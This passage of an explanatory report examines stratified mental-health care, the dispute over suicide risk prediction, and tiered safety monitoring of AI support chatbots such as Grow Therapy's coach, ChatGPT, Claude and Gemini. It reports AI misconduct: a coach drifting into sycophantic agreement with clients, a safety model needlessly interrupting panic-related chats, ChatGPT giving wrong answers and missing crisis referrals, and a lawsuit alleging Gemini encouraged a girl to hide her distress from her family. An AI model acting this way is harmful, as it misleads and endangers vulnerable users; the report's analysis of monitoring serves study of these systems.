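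Delgadillo and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come entirely from giving more people high-intensity treatment, rather than from the matching. In the stratified group, 56.9% had high-intensity treatment at some point, compared with 29.1% of the stepped group, where only 28 people moved up to it. To separate the two explanations, a trial would need a third group that got as much high-intensity treatment as the stratified group, but without the algorithm choosing who received it.

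A service also needs to know who will gain most from extra treatment, but the algorithm only predicts who will do badly. Suppose one patient has a 30% chance of remission with guided self-help and a 35% chance with full therapy, while another has chances of 50% and 65%. The algorithm would give the first patient priority for full therapy because their outlook is worse, although the second would gain three times as much. Delgadillo and colleagues similarly suggest that some complex patients may have chronic conditions that don't respond to anything these services offer.

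The trial doesn't show that matching is ineffective for complex cases, either. It included only 225 of them, and the interval for their result includes both a large benefit and some harm. The difference between the odds ratios for complex and standard cases is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

### A service that went the other way

Boyd, Baker and Reilly (2019) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Impact of a progressive stepped care approach*. The service they studied, in north-east England, at first sent patients whom clinicians judged severe or complex straight to high-intensity therapy. Waiting lists for this therapy became unacceptably long, while low-intensity staff had time to spare. The service then switched to starting nearly everyone on low-intensity treatment, even some people with PTSD or social anxiety. The share of patients starting on high-intensity treatment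 fell from 23% to 7.6%.

Boyd and colleagues compared the second year, under the old system, with the fourth, under the new one. Recovery rose from 40% to 49%, and the odds of recovery were 1.53 times as high after adjustment. Patients with severe depression also did better, with an odds ratio of 1.61. Dropout fell slightly, from 21.7% to 19.5%. This evidence suggests that a high score at entry is a poor reason to skip the low-intensity step.

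But the study compares two years in one service, and other things may have changed in between. Staff may have become more experienced, for instance, although Boyd and colleagues point out that the service was losing staff and taking on trainees. They couldn't account for waiting times or diagnoses, and they included only people who had attended at least two sessions. They also adjusted for the reason each patient was discharged, which treatment itself affects, so the odds ratio is hard to interpret.

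The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Boyd and colleagues tested sorting by clinicians' judgement, and the 2017 records suggest that clinicians' judgements have little in common with the algorithm's predictions. Capacity also matters, because sending someone straight to intensive therapy helps only if a therapist is available soon, and in Boyd's service one often wasn't.

### Newer tests

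A larger trial of the app, StratCare-2, is under way. The Health Research Authority's *StratCare Trial 2* describes a plan to enrol 1,252 patients and follow them up after 6, 12 and 18 months. These fixed times would correct a weakness of the first trial, which measured each patient at their last session, whenever that was. Peter Bower and Simon Gilbody, whose definition of stepped care appears earlier, are on the project's leadership group, according to the University of Sheffield's *StratCare-2*. TrialX's *StratCare Trial 2* still listed the study as recruiting in August 2026. The main outcome is depression 12 months after enrolment, so full results can't arrive before the second half of 2027. The trial again compares the app with usual stepped care, and a good result could again come from patients getting more therapy instead of better matching.

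In *Stratified Care in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (2024), Jamieson, Putman and colleagues retrained the method on 953 patient records in Ontario. They tried two cut-offs for classifying a patient as complex. The first flagged 257 patients and the second flagged 51. Of the 238 patients who failed to improve on both depression and anxiety, the first cut-off flagged 100 and the second flagged 25.

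Jamieson and colleagues report the highest accuracy, 74.9%, for the cut-off that flagged 51 people. Flagging nobody would have been right 75.0% of the time, because three-quarters of the patients were "standard". They also found the algorithm more accurate than clinicians, but the comparison is unfair to the clinicians because they counted a decision to send someone to intensive therapy as a mistake if the therapy worked, since a patient who improved wasn't "complex".

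American researchers are testing a similar system with students. In the STAND programme (Screening and Treatment for Anxiety and Depression), students fill in an online questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 100. According to *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, students who scored from 35 to 74 got online support, with or without a coach, and those who scored 75 or more saw a clinician. *A Novel and Integrated Digitally Supported System of Care* reports that only 5 of the 516 students who began care had to move to a higher level. However, there was no control group, and only 14% of the students offered care took it up.

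A new STAND trial may come closer to isolating the effect of matching. The protocol, *A randomized controlled trial on using predictive algorithm*, describes a plan to randomise 1,000 community college students to placement by symptom severity alone or by an algorithm with many inputs. Both groups have access to the same treatments. If similar shares of each group end up with a clinician, any difference in results should come from which students were chosen to see one.

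### Ethnicity and other inputs

StratCare uses ethnicity to predict a patient's outlook, and BiotechHunter's *StratCare Trial 2* lists it as an input in the new trial. Ethnicity had very little influence in the 2017 model, where the lasso gave it no weight for depression and 0.007 for anxiety, compared with 0.067 for unemployment. The anxiety weight pushed patients from ethnic minorities towards the complex group, and so towards more treatment.

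Using ethnicity as an input can still cause problems. If a service has treated minority patients badly, they will have recovered less often, and a model trained on its records will predict poor recovery from their ethnicity when the cause was the service's treatment of them. Removing ethnicity wouldn't necessarily solve this, since employment and neighbourhood carry some of the same information.

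It matters whether the predictions work equally well for everyone. One standard is *equal opportunity*, which requires a model to have the same sensitivity in every group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* explains another, *demographic parity*, which requires the predictions to be independent of group membership. A model can't always meet both, because some groups actually have worse outcomes. The first StratCare trial provides little evidence on either standard, because only 45 of its 951 patients were not White.

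*Fairness-Aware Machine Learning for Predicting Recovery and Dropout in NHS Talking Therapies* (Shipman and Ushakova, 2026) used data on 33,341 patients. The sensitivity of its ordinary models differed by more than 40 percentage points between age groups and more than 30 between ethnic groups. A model trained to reduce these gaps lost little overall accuracy. It cut the age gap by up to 84% but the ethnic gap by only about 40%, which would leave 18 points of a 30-point gap. Models can perform even worse for very small groups. A Welsh model described in *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* did not identify any of the Black children who had a mental health diagnosis.

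### Setting a tier at sign-up

An AI support service could do the same by assigning each user a level of oversight at sign-up, based on a questionnaire, their age (which some chatbots already use) or their history of treatment and crises. Users with a worrying history would then get closer attention from the first conversation. The questionnaire would also give the service a starting score for tracking improvement.

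A chatbot's predictions would probably be less accurate than StratCare's, which are only modestly accurate even after a 40-minute interview with people who came for treatment and had good reason to answer honestly. Many chatbot users aren't seeking mental health help, and some would play down their distress if they knew that a high score meant a stranger might read their conversations. StratCare also predicts whether people will fail to recover, not whether they are in danger, and the English services in the trial didn't accept people at acute risk of suicide.

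In Ontario, the choice of cut-off changed the number of patients classed as complex fivefold, and a company with few reviewers would be tempted to choose whichever cut-off suited its staffing. Unfair predictions would be harder to excuse in a chatbot service, because a higher tier may bring surveillance without extra help. StratCare's patients can discuss the recommendation and turn it down, and a chatbot company could offer its users the same choice.

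A tier set at sign-up would also go out of date. Wolitzky-Taylor, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Anxiety and depression in emerging adults*, argue that systems of care must adapt as people's needs change. The woman who lost her job and her marriage in one week would have started in the lowest tier. The service would notice that she was now in danger only if it kept checking the conversations of people it had classed as low-risk.

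## The case against sorting people by suicide risk

Once a service rates someone as low-risk, its staff may stop looking for signs of danger. Opponents of suicide risk ratings think this makes the ratings unsafe, however carefully staff assign them. Their view is now official guidance in England.

### What the guidance forbids

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm (NG225), England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat and whom to discharge. NICE also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for any of these purposes. NG225 covers only people who have harmed themselves.

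NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, extends the ban to all mental health practitioners in England and to patients of every age. NHS England calls it "unacceptable" to use static risk stratification, which sorts patients into fixed categories such as low, medium and high. It wants services to remove these categories from their electronic records, and practitioners to stop using them even when a manager asks for a rating.

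Both bodies argue that the predictions are poor and that risk changes too fast for a fixed category. Suicidal impulses can shift within minutes, and many people who act on one had no plan to do so shortly before. Services have also used low ratings to turn people away. In NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), committee members recall that people who had self-harmed could get some treatments only if staff rated them high-risk. *New guidance for self-harm* (Mughal, Burton and colleagues, 2023), written by members of that committee, adds that the ratings give clinicians false reassurance. One parent who advised NHS England had a son who died the day after staff asked him three questions from a checklist and rated him low-risk.

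### What replaces a rating

The clinician and patient work out together what makes the patient more or less safe. This shared account, called a formulation, replaces the risk rating. NHS England wants it to cover, at a minimum, the patient's current difficulties with staying safe and what increases or reduces the danger.

Its example is Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed and has not ruled out another attempt. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels that he is a burden. He is close to his brother, finds exercise helpful and hopes to start another business. These details, unlike a rating of "high", give a clinician reason to talk to Jamil about his drinking and ask whether he wants his brother involved.

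The formulation leads to a safety plan, which the patient writes with the clinician and keeps. It lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people and places that offer distraction, friends or relatives to ask for help, professional contacts, and ways to make the patient's surroundings safer. The patient and clinician revise it as circumstances change.

The evidence for these replacements is also limited. Mughal and colleagues explain that NICE asks staff only to "consider" safety plans because there were few good randomised trials. They cite a later trial in emergency departments, in which an improvement programme that emphasised safety planning seemed to cut acute visits for suicidal behaviour by almost half.

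### The low-risk paradox

According to NHS England, 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day, and five of them are in contact with mental health services. Staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England takes this pattern, known as the low-risk paradox, as proof that prediction tools and risk categories "don't work".

An example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a service has 10,000 patients. Staff rate 500 of them high-risk, and 1% of these, or 5 people, die by suicide within a year. They rate the other 9,500 low-risk, and 0.2% of these, or 19 people, die by suicide. The low-risk group accounts for 79% of the deaths, almost exactly NHS England's figure, even though patients in the high-risk group are five times as likely to die by suicide as those in the low-risk group. Most of the deaths are in the low-risk group because it has 19 times as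 many patients.

If staff had assigned the same number of low-risk ratings at random, we would expect 95% of the deaths to be in the low-risk group, so the ratings in the example carry some information. But if staff had rated only 79% of patients low-risk, and 79% of the deaths were in that group, the ratings would be no better than chance. We therefore can't judge whether ratings work from the four-in-five figure unless we also know what share of all patients staff rated low-risk.

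The example also shows the danger of cutting care for patients with a low rating. Suppose the service gives its 500 high-risk patients extra help that halves their death rate, which is a generous assumption. This prevents an average of 2.5 deaths a year, compared with 0.6 if the service had picked 500 patients at random. But suppose the service pays for this help by cutting follow-up for everyone else. If the death rate in the low-risk group then rises by just over an eighth, from 0.2% to about 0.23%, the cuts cause as many deaths as the extra help prevents. The service must therefore not use a low rating as a reason to reduce protection, though it may still have good reason to give high-risk patients more.

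Real death rates can be lower than in this example, which makes prediction harder. Overall, 0.24% of the invented patients died within the year. *Can risk assessment predict suicide in secondary mental healthcare?*, which uses records from a London mental health trust, reports a rate of about 0.1% a year.

### How accurate the predictions are

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 53 studies covering 35 million records. Most were cohort studies, which follow a whole group of people and count how many later harm themselves or die by suicide. The others were case-control studies, which compare people known to have done so with people who have not. This design tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

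| Outcome predicted | Type of study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 45% | 95% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Cohort | 46% | 95% | 2.1% | 17% |
| Either | Cohort | 46% | 93% | 1.6% | 9% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Case-control | 82% | 91% | 2.1% | 16% |

In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who died by suicide, and about 94% of the people they flagged did not die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models are not accurate enough to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive treatment. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so these figures may be too favourable.

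However, people the models flag are roughly 15 times as likely to die by suicide as people they don't. At the pooled values, about 6% of flagged people die by suicide, compared with 0.4% of unflagged people. More than half of the deaths are still among unflagged people, so the low-risk paradox can arise even with a much more informative rating than the one in the example.

Results for adolescents are similar. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a pooled sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 96% for predicting self-injury without suicidal intent. Older questionnaires and scales also predicted poorly. *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* cites a pooled positive predictive value of 5.5% for them over an average follow-up of more than five years. Spittal and colleagues consider machine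 learning no better than these older tools.

Clinicians' unaided judgement may be even worse. In the largest comparison of clinicians with a structured tool, they scored 57% on the ranking measure used earlier for StratCare, little better than guessing. The interval ran from 36% to 73%, so they could have been moderately good at ranking risk. Many clinicians also have little faith in prediction. In the survey reported in *The impact of patient death and suicide on mental health professionals*, 98% rated suicide in specialist mental health care as less than 60% predictable.

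Spittal and colleagues also calculated the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, for a model ten times as likely to flag someone who will die by suicide as someone who won't. For suicide within a year, it would be 17% among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, about 5% among people leaving a psychiatric hospital and 0.1% in the general population. A prediction is most useful in the first days after discharge, but so few people die in that time that an even smaller share of the flags would be correct.

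### The case for keeping prediction

The main defence of prediction comes from Seena Fazel's group at Oxford, which has built several of the models. *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, the paper that introduced the group's OxSATS model, points out that most health systems can't offer 8 to 12 sessions of individual therapy to everyone who self-harms. Somebody has to choose who gets the therapy, and without a model that person relies on judgement alone.

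Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics put too much weight on positive predictive value, because a false alarm may lead to help that is harmless and useful in other ways. They cite an economic study that estimated how accurate a model must be to be cost-effective in American primary care. Safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide, and cognitive behavioural therapy if at least 0.2% would. Spittal and colleagues' figure of 6% is far above both thresholds, but it comes from groups with a higher death rate than ordinary primary care patients.

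Seyedsalehi and Fazel would also replace categories with probabilities, as doctors do when they estimate someone's ten-year risk of heart disease. Two patients just above and just below a cut-off have nearly the same risk, but a service that uses categories may treat them quite differently. Using probabilities avoids this, unless places are limited and the service has to choose between patients with similar risks.

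The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found 167 models, but researchers had tested only 14 of them on new groups of patients. Five performed well at ranking people by risk and estimating how high the risk was. The review concludes that pessimism about suicide prediction "is not evidence-based". That seems too strong, because the review also rated every study that developed a model, and all but two of the 29 tests on new patients, as at high risk of bias.

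The newest test is of OxSATS, which Fazel's group developed from Swedish records. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, applied it to 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after self-harm, 106 of whom died by suicide within a year. The model ranked a patient who died above one who didn't about 73% of the time, but it predicted nearly twice as many deaths as there were. After the researchers adjusted it to fit the Oxford data, its predictions matched the actual number of deaths, as one would expect. They suggest using OxSATS within a full clinical assessment to help identify people who could benefit from closer follow-up.

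Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, also criticise how NICE reached its decision. They point out that the ban on risk tools rests on two studies. One compared ratings by emergency staff with those by mental health staff, and the other compared nurses' ratings with psychiatrists'. Neither tested whether patients do better when staff use no rating. NICE acknowledged that the studies didn't meet its own criteria and that it had relied mostly on the committee's experience. NICE's review question explicitly included machine learning and artificial intelligence, yet the committee decided not to call for more research because it thought new evidence was unlikely to affect practice.

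Seyedsalehi and Fazel add that NHS England then extended the ban to all mental health patients without a new review of the evidence. They contrast this with American guidance for veterans and the armed forces, which supports screening with validated tools and treats prediction models as a research priority. They accept that services might use a model to deny care, but point out that clinicians can deny care without one, and that nobody has shown which happens more.

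These are fair criticisms of how NICE made its decision, but they don't show that the tools help patients. Spittal and colleagues have since supplied much of the evidence on accuracy that the NICE review lacked, and most of it is unfavourable to the tools. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Fazel helped develop OxSATS, and Nav Kapur, one of Spittal's co-authors, sat on the NICE committee and led one of its two studies.

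Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many patients a service can treat. Spittal and colleagues cite a study in which the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. They object that a service that treated only this group would miss most of the people who die and give intensive treatment to many who don't need it. Fazel's group could reply that, by treating this group, a service with room for only one patient in twenty would reach almost half of the people in greatest danger. If the service can offer effective aftercare to everyone, as Spittal and colleagues recommend, it has much less need to predict risk. Accuracy figures can't show whether acting on a prediction prevents deaths.

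### A complaint from the other direction

In *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, a letter to the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025) agree with NHS England that staff should stop using risk categories. But they complain that NHS England hasn't fully given up the idea of managing risk, because its guidance still requires a "risk formulation" at every psychosocial assessment, without defining the term. They fear that clinicians will take this as an instruction to keep predicting suicide by other means, and would rather speak of need, distress and shared understanding.

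The complaint about the definition is only partly fair. NHS England takes the phrase "risk formulation" from NG225 but mostly uses "safety formulation" itself. NICE's *Terms used in this guideline* defines a risk formulation as a joint summary of the person's "current risks and difficulties" and the reasons for them. Clinicians still have to judge risk under this definition, so the tension that Huber and colleagues describe is real.

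It is also hard to see how a service could avoid such judgements. NHS England asks practitioners to tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period, and gives the example "I'm very concerned about their safety today". A colleague who hears this will presumably act faster than one who hears "I'm a little concerned about next month". This still ranks patients by danger, but for a stated period rather than as a permanent label.

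### Which AI tiers the objection reaches

NICE and NHS England did not write their guidance for chatbot companies, so it applies to those companies only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a company gives a user a fixed label, such as a tier set at sign-up based on a questionnaire or a history of crises, because the company would then be using a long-range prediction to decide who gets attention.

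The positive predictive value would also be lower than in a clinic. Suppose a service has a million users who die by suicide at the general population rate used by Spittal and colleagues, 1 in 10,000 a year. A model with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95.5% would flag about 45,000 users, of whom 45 would die by suicide within the year. The other 55 deaths would be among users it didn't flag. By the American estimates, a positive predictive value of 0.1% might still justify a safety plan and a phone call, but not a course of therapy. Those estimates leave out the loss of privacy for the nearly 45,000 other flagged users if reviewers read their conversations.

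Responding to what a user says now is different from sorting users by risk, and both bodies expect clinicians to respond to patients in this way. NICE tells staff who see someone after self-harm to find out as soon as possible whether there is immediate concern about the person's safety. Family doctors should prioritise referrals when distress or suicidal intent is rising, and patients who still cause concern after an assessment should get follow-up within 48 hours. Escalating a conversation because a user has just described a plan to die is much closer to these practices than to assigning the user a risk category. Whether software can reliably recognise such a moment is a separate question.

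The objection does apply to how the service treats everyone else. NHS England warns that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, and tells practitioners not to take a denial at face value. A user who has said nothing alarming may therefore still be in danger. A company that treats every unflagged conversation as safe in effect rates those users as low risk.

Some systems fall in between, such as OpenAI's temporary notes on earlier signs of risk. NHS England tells practitioners to read a patient's earlier notes and safety plans, so keeping a record of past danger isn't itself the problem. But a note can influence how the system treats a user long after the crisis has passed. Such notes are easier to defend if they expire, only ever increase the attention a user gets, and don't weaken checks on users without them.

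Even a well-timed escalation meets only part of the guidance, because a formulation requires a conversation with the person. A reviewer who only reads Jamil's messages might see that he is in danger tonight, but somebody would probably have to talk to him to learn that migraines make the danger worse, or whether he wants his brother to know.

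## The case for tiered monitoring of AI support

Supporters of tiered monitoring think software can be worth using even when most of its flags are mistakes, because it greatly reduces the number of users reviewers have to check. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a reviewer who picked users at random would check about 670 to find one. If the reviewer checked only people flagged by the imaginary test from the first section, which was wrong about 88% of the people it flagged, that number would fall to about eight.

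They also think tiers can limit the harm from those mistakes, because a first flag can lead only to a careful reply or a helpline number, and the service can save more intrusive measures for stronger signs of danger. Staff then read fewer private conversations than they would under full review. Users in the lowest tier can still benefit, because a service can improve the chatbot for everyone. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that changes to ChatGPT's default model had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

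### Grow Therapy's system

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered system in daily use at Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians. Patients can talk to the company's AI coach between therapy sessions, and held 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months.

If each review took ten minutes, about 39 full-time reviewers could have read all of those conversations, so cost alone doesn't rule out full review here. But the coach is meant to help outside office hours, and if a clinician had to approve every reply before the client saw it, someone who wrote at midnight might wait until morning. Scult and colleagues also argue that people who check long runs of harmless output stop noticing the rare failures.

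The first layer of their system limits what the coach does. Clinical psychologists wrote its instructions, which tell it to help clients reflect and practise skills from established therapies. It must not diagnose, recommend medication, guide someone through trauma or handle a crisis, and it directs clients to their therapist instead. The company tests each new version on simulated conversations that become increasingly worrying. In one, a client asks for advice about anxiety and gradually reveals that they are misusing a prescribed medicine. Other tests check that the coach doesn't escalate conversations that carry little risk.

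During a real conversation, two language models process each message at the same time. One drafts the coach's reply. The other looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency, and takes the client's context into account instead of matching a list of words. The response depends on how worrying the message is:

- If the second model finds no safety issue, the client gets the coach's reply as usual.
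- At lower levels of concern, the coach checks on the client's safety and offers resources. When a client describes conflict in a relationship, for example, it may ask whether they feel safe at home.
- At higher levels, such as active suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources including the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, and alerts the client's therapist. The therapist decides whether to restore access.

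Therapists can also read their clients' conversations with the coach, and can switch it off for one client or for all of them.

The third layer is meant to find faults in the system as a whole. Another language model scores every conversation for qualities such as safety, empathy and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then review some of the conversations, giving priority to safety events and sampling low-scoring and unusually long conversations at higher rates. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to check for problems the software missed.

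### What the clinicians found

Clinicians were about four times as likely to confirm a conversation as poor if the software had flagged it. Scult and colleagues conclude that the flags capture a substantial proportion of the problems, but this depends on the share of conversations flagged, which they don't report. If that share is f, the flagged group contains 4f ÷ (1 + 3f) of the poor conversations. Flagging 5% of conversations would therefore capture only 17% of the poor ones, and capturing half would require flagging 20%.

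These flags were for poor quality, such as taking the client's side in a quarrel, so the fourfold figure is weak evidence of how well the safety model recognises someone in danger. Scult and colleagues also don't say whether the clinicians could see the software's score, which might have influenced their ratings.

Clinicians were less likely to find fault with a flagged conversation if the safety model had also intervened in it. Scult and colleagues think the intervention had already corrected the problem in many of these conversations. The scoring model may also give low marks to conversations that the safety model has cut short, whether or not anything was wrong with them.

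The review led to at least two changes. Clinicians noticed that the safety model was unnecessarily interrupting conversations to send people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company adjusted the thresholds, and a later evaluation found fewer needless interruptions and no loss of detection, although Scult and colleagues give no figures for either.

Clinicians also found that the coach agreed too readily with clients' complaints about other people. Over a long conversation, its replies moved closer to the client's view, so the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation it could use. This kind of fault would be hard to detect from safety alerts alone, because nobody in the conversation is in obvious danger.

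A random sample can miss rare faults, even if it is good at finding common ones. If clinicians read 1,000 unflagged conversations and found no missed crises, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 1,000 missed crises in the ten months. To estimate how often the safety model misses someone in danger, the company would need a much larger sample or another source of information, such as therapists' records of crises.

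Scult and colleagues report no such estimate, so the safety model's sensitivity is unknown. They also don't say how many alerts therapists received or how quickly the therapists responded. The only results for clients come from software, which detected more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations and greater motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. There was no comparison group, and a client can leave a chat feeling hopeful without getting better over the following months. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

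The system also depends on each client already having a therapist who knows them, an arrangement that general-purpose chatbots lack. This makes the highest tier close to a real handoff. But the alert arrives in the therapist's online portal, so a therapist might not see a late Saturday alert until Monday. Until then, the client would have a paused chat and a helpline number.

Boit and Patil propose a similar design in *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*. Besides checking the user's message for risk, their system would filter the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. This addition could catch a harmful answer to a message that seemed harmless. The design is still a proposal, with no results from patients.

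### Tiers inside ChatGPT

ChatGPT has several measures that work like tiers. The lightest switches the conversation to a different model, overriding the user's choice. In September 2025, OpenAI planned to do this in conversations with signs of acute distress, because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. By the end of that month, the company was testing the switch on sensitive and emotional topics more broadly, and The Decoder reported that users could find out about it only by asking. Such a broad trigger is practical because a switch takes up no reviewer's time.

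Over a longer period, ChatGPT keeps notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, on earlier signs that a user may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or harming others. In OpenAI's internal tests, which used deliberately difficult cases spread over several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many responses were still unsafe. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note could affect ChatGPT's responses to that user for as long as the system keeps the note.

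ChatGPT also sorts users by age, which is the closest it comes to a tier set at sign-up. OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system uses the topics people discuss, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long they have had it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), people who give their age as 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, automatically get a more restricted version with less material such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and unhealthy dieting advice.

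The prediction can change, so an adult's account may move into the teenage version. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the adult can leave it by proving their age to an outside company with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI then stops predicting their age.

This tier depends on age, so a contented 15-year-old and one in despair get the same restrictions. The tier also mainly affects what ChatGPT will discuss. A parent can monitor the teenager more closely only if the two link their accounts.

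An independent test suggests that the sorting often fails. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teenage version over many days, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI's promise to move people who state their age may apply only to the age they give at sign-up. Either way, a 13-year-old who lies about their age at sign-up could go without the extra protection indefinitely. The Institute is part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media and takes some of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it evaluates.

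### Alerts to parents

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's may get an alert if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating. The company may also alert the parent when it deactivates the teenager's account over violent conversations, although the review process may differ in those cases. The alert briefly describes the concern and may suggest sources of support, but it doesn't include the conversation. Either person can end the alerts by unlinking the accounts at any time, and ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does so.

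The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

Other explanations are possible. OpenAI warns that alerts may not work for the first few hours after linking, and human reviewers may have dismissed some of the test conversations. But if the Institute is right, the alerts would miss a teenager who turns to ChatGPT for the first time in a crisis. In the same tests, ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases that called for a referral.

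The alerts also stop when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older, regardless of how that person is doing. A clinic would want to know how a patient was doing before reducing their care. A young person who wants the same protection after that point has to name a contact under the separate Trusted Contact scheme.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, its opt-in scheme for alerting a friend or relative, in May 2026. The user can name only one person, who has a week to accept the invitation. After that, an alert involves the following steps, according to OpenAI:

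1. Automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. A message tells the user that the company may notify their contact. It encourages them to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text or in the app.

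The notice gives only the general reason and asks the contact to check in. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the contact doesn't see any of the chat and isn't expected to act as a counsellor. It also says no conversation will go to human review under the scheme unless the user has seen the message in step 2. This makes the scheme unusually open, because the user knows about the escalation before anyone acts on it. OpenAI describes the reviewers as trained but doesn't say they are clinicians.

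Requiring people to opt in reduces the reviewers' work, but it leaves most people in danger without a contact to alert unless many sign up. Suppose one user in twenty had an active contact, and people in danger were as likely as anyone else to have one. Of the 1.35 million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, 67,500 would have a contact. At ten minutes each, their cases would keep about 320 reviewers busy. OpenAI calls its team small, so probably either far fewer people have signed up or the threshold for review is much higher than explicit signs of planning.

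OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. In September 2026, four months after the launch, NPR tested how easily users could find the feature. The reporter, an editor and several other ChatGPT users had never seen it mentioned. A producer opened a new account, and the set-up didn't mention it either. When the producer asked about it by voice, ChatGPT said it saw no such feature and suggested another app might have one. It gave the right answer only after the reporter specified that the question was about ChatGPT.

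OpenAI replied that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The test was small and informal, but waiting until a crisis to mention the feature is a weakness, because the user must then choose someone, send an invitation and wait for a reply before any alert is possible. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

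People with experience of suicidal thoughts also seem to want to choose a contact in advance, while they are thinking clearly. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who liked the idea. But these members already knew that human contact helped them. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up.

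### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic uses a lighter measure in its chatbot, Claude. A classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts. When it detects them, Anthropic displays a banner that offers a chat with a trained person, a helpline or local services, and the user decides whether to contact anyone. The banner can also appear when someone asks how to help a friend in distress or writes fiction with suicide as a theme.

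Such a broad trigger would be unacceptable if it paused the conversation or alerted a relative, but a novelist who sets it off can ignore a banner. In tests from March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and kept offering them when testers objected or tried to change the subject.

Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* says that Claude may also offer a digital safety plan. Users make the plan themselves, although NHS England wants a clinician involved. A clinician could ask about things users might not think to include.

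*Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini filters its replies to children but could not alert their parents as of November 2026. Google appears to be building such alerts. That month, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued the company. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), which presents her side of the case, alleges that she used the chatbot on a school laptop for months, that it encouraged her to hide her distress from her family, and that neither her parents nor her school received an alert.

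### Single messages, trends and the way back down

| Measure | What triggers it | Message or trend | Who acts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow Therapy, lower concern | Possible distress or danger | Message, read in context | The AI coach checks in | The chat continues |
| Grow Therapy, higher concern | Active suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other danger | Message, read in context | Software pauses the chat, then the therapist takes over | The therapist restores access |
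| ChatGPT, model switch | Sensitive or emotional topic | Message | Software | The switch is temporary |
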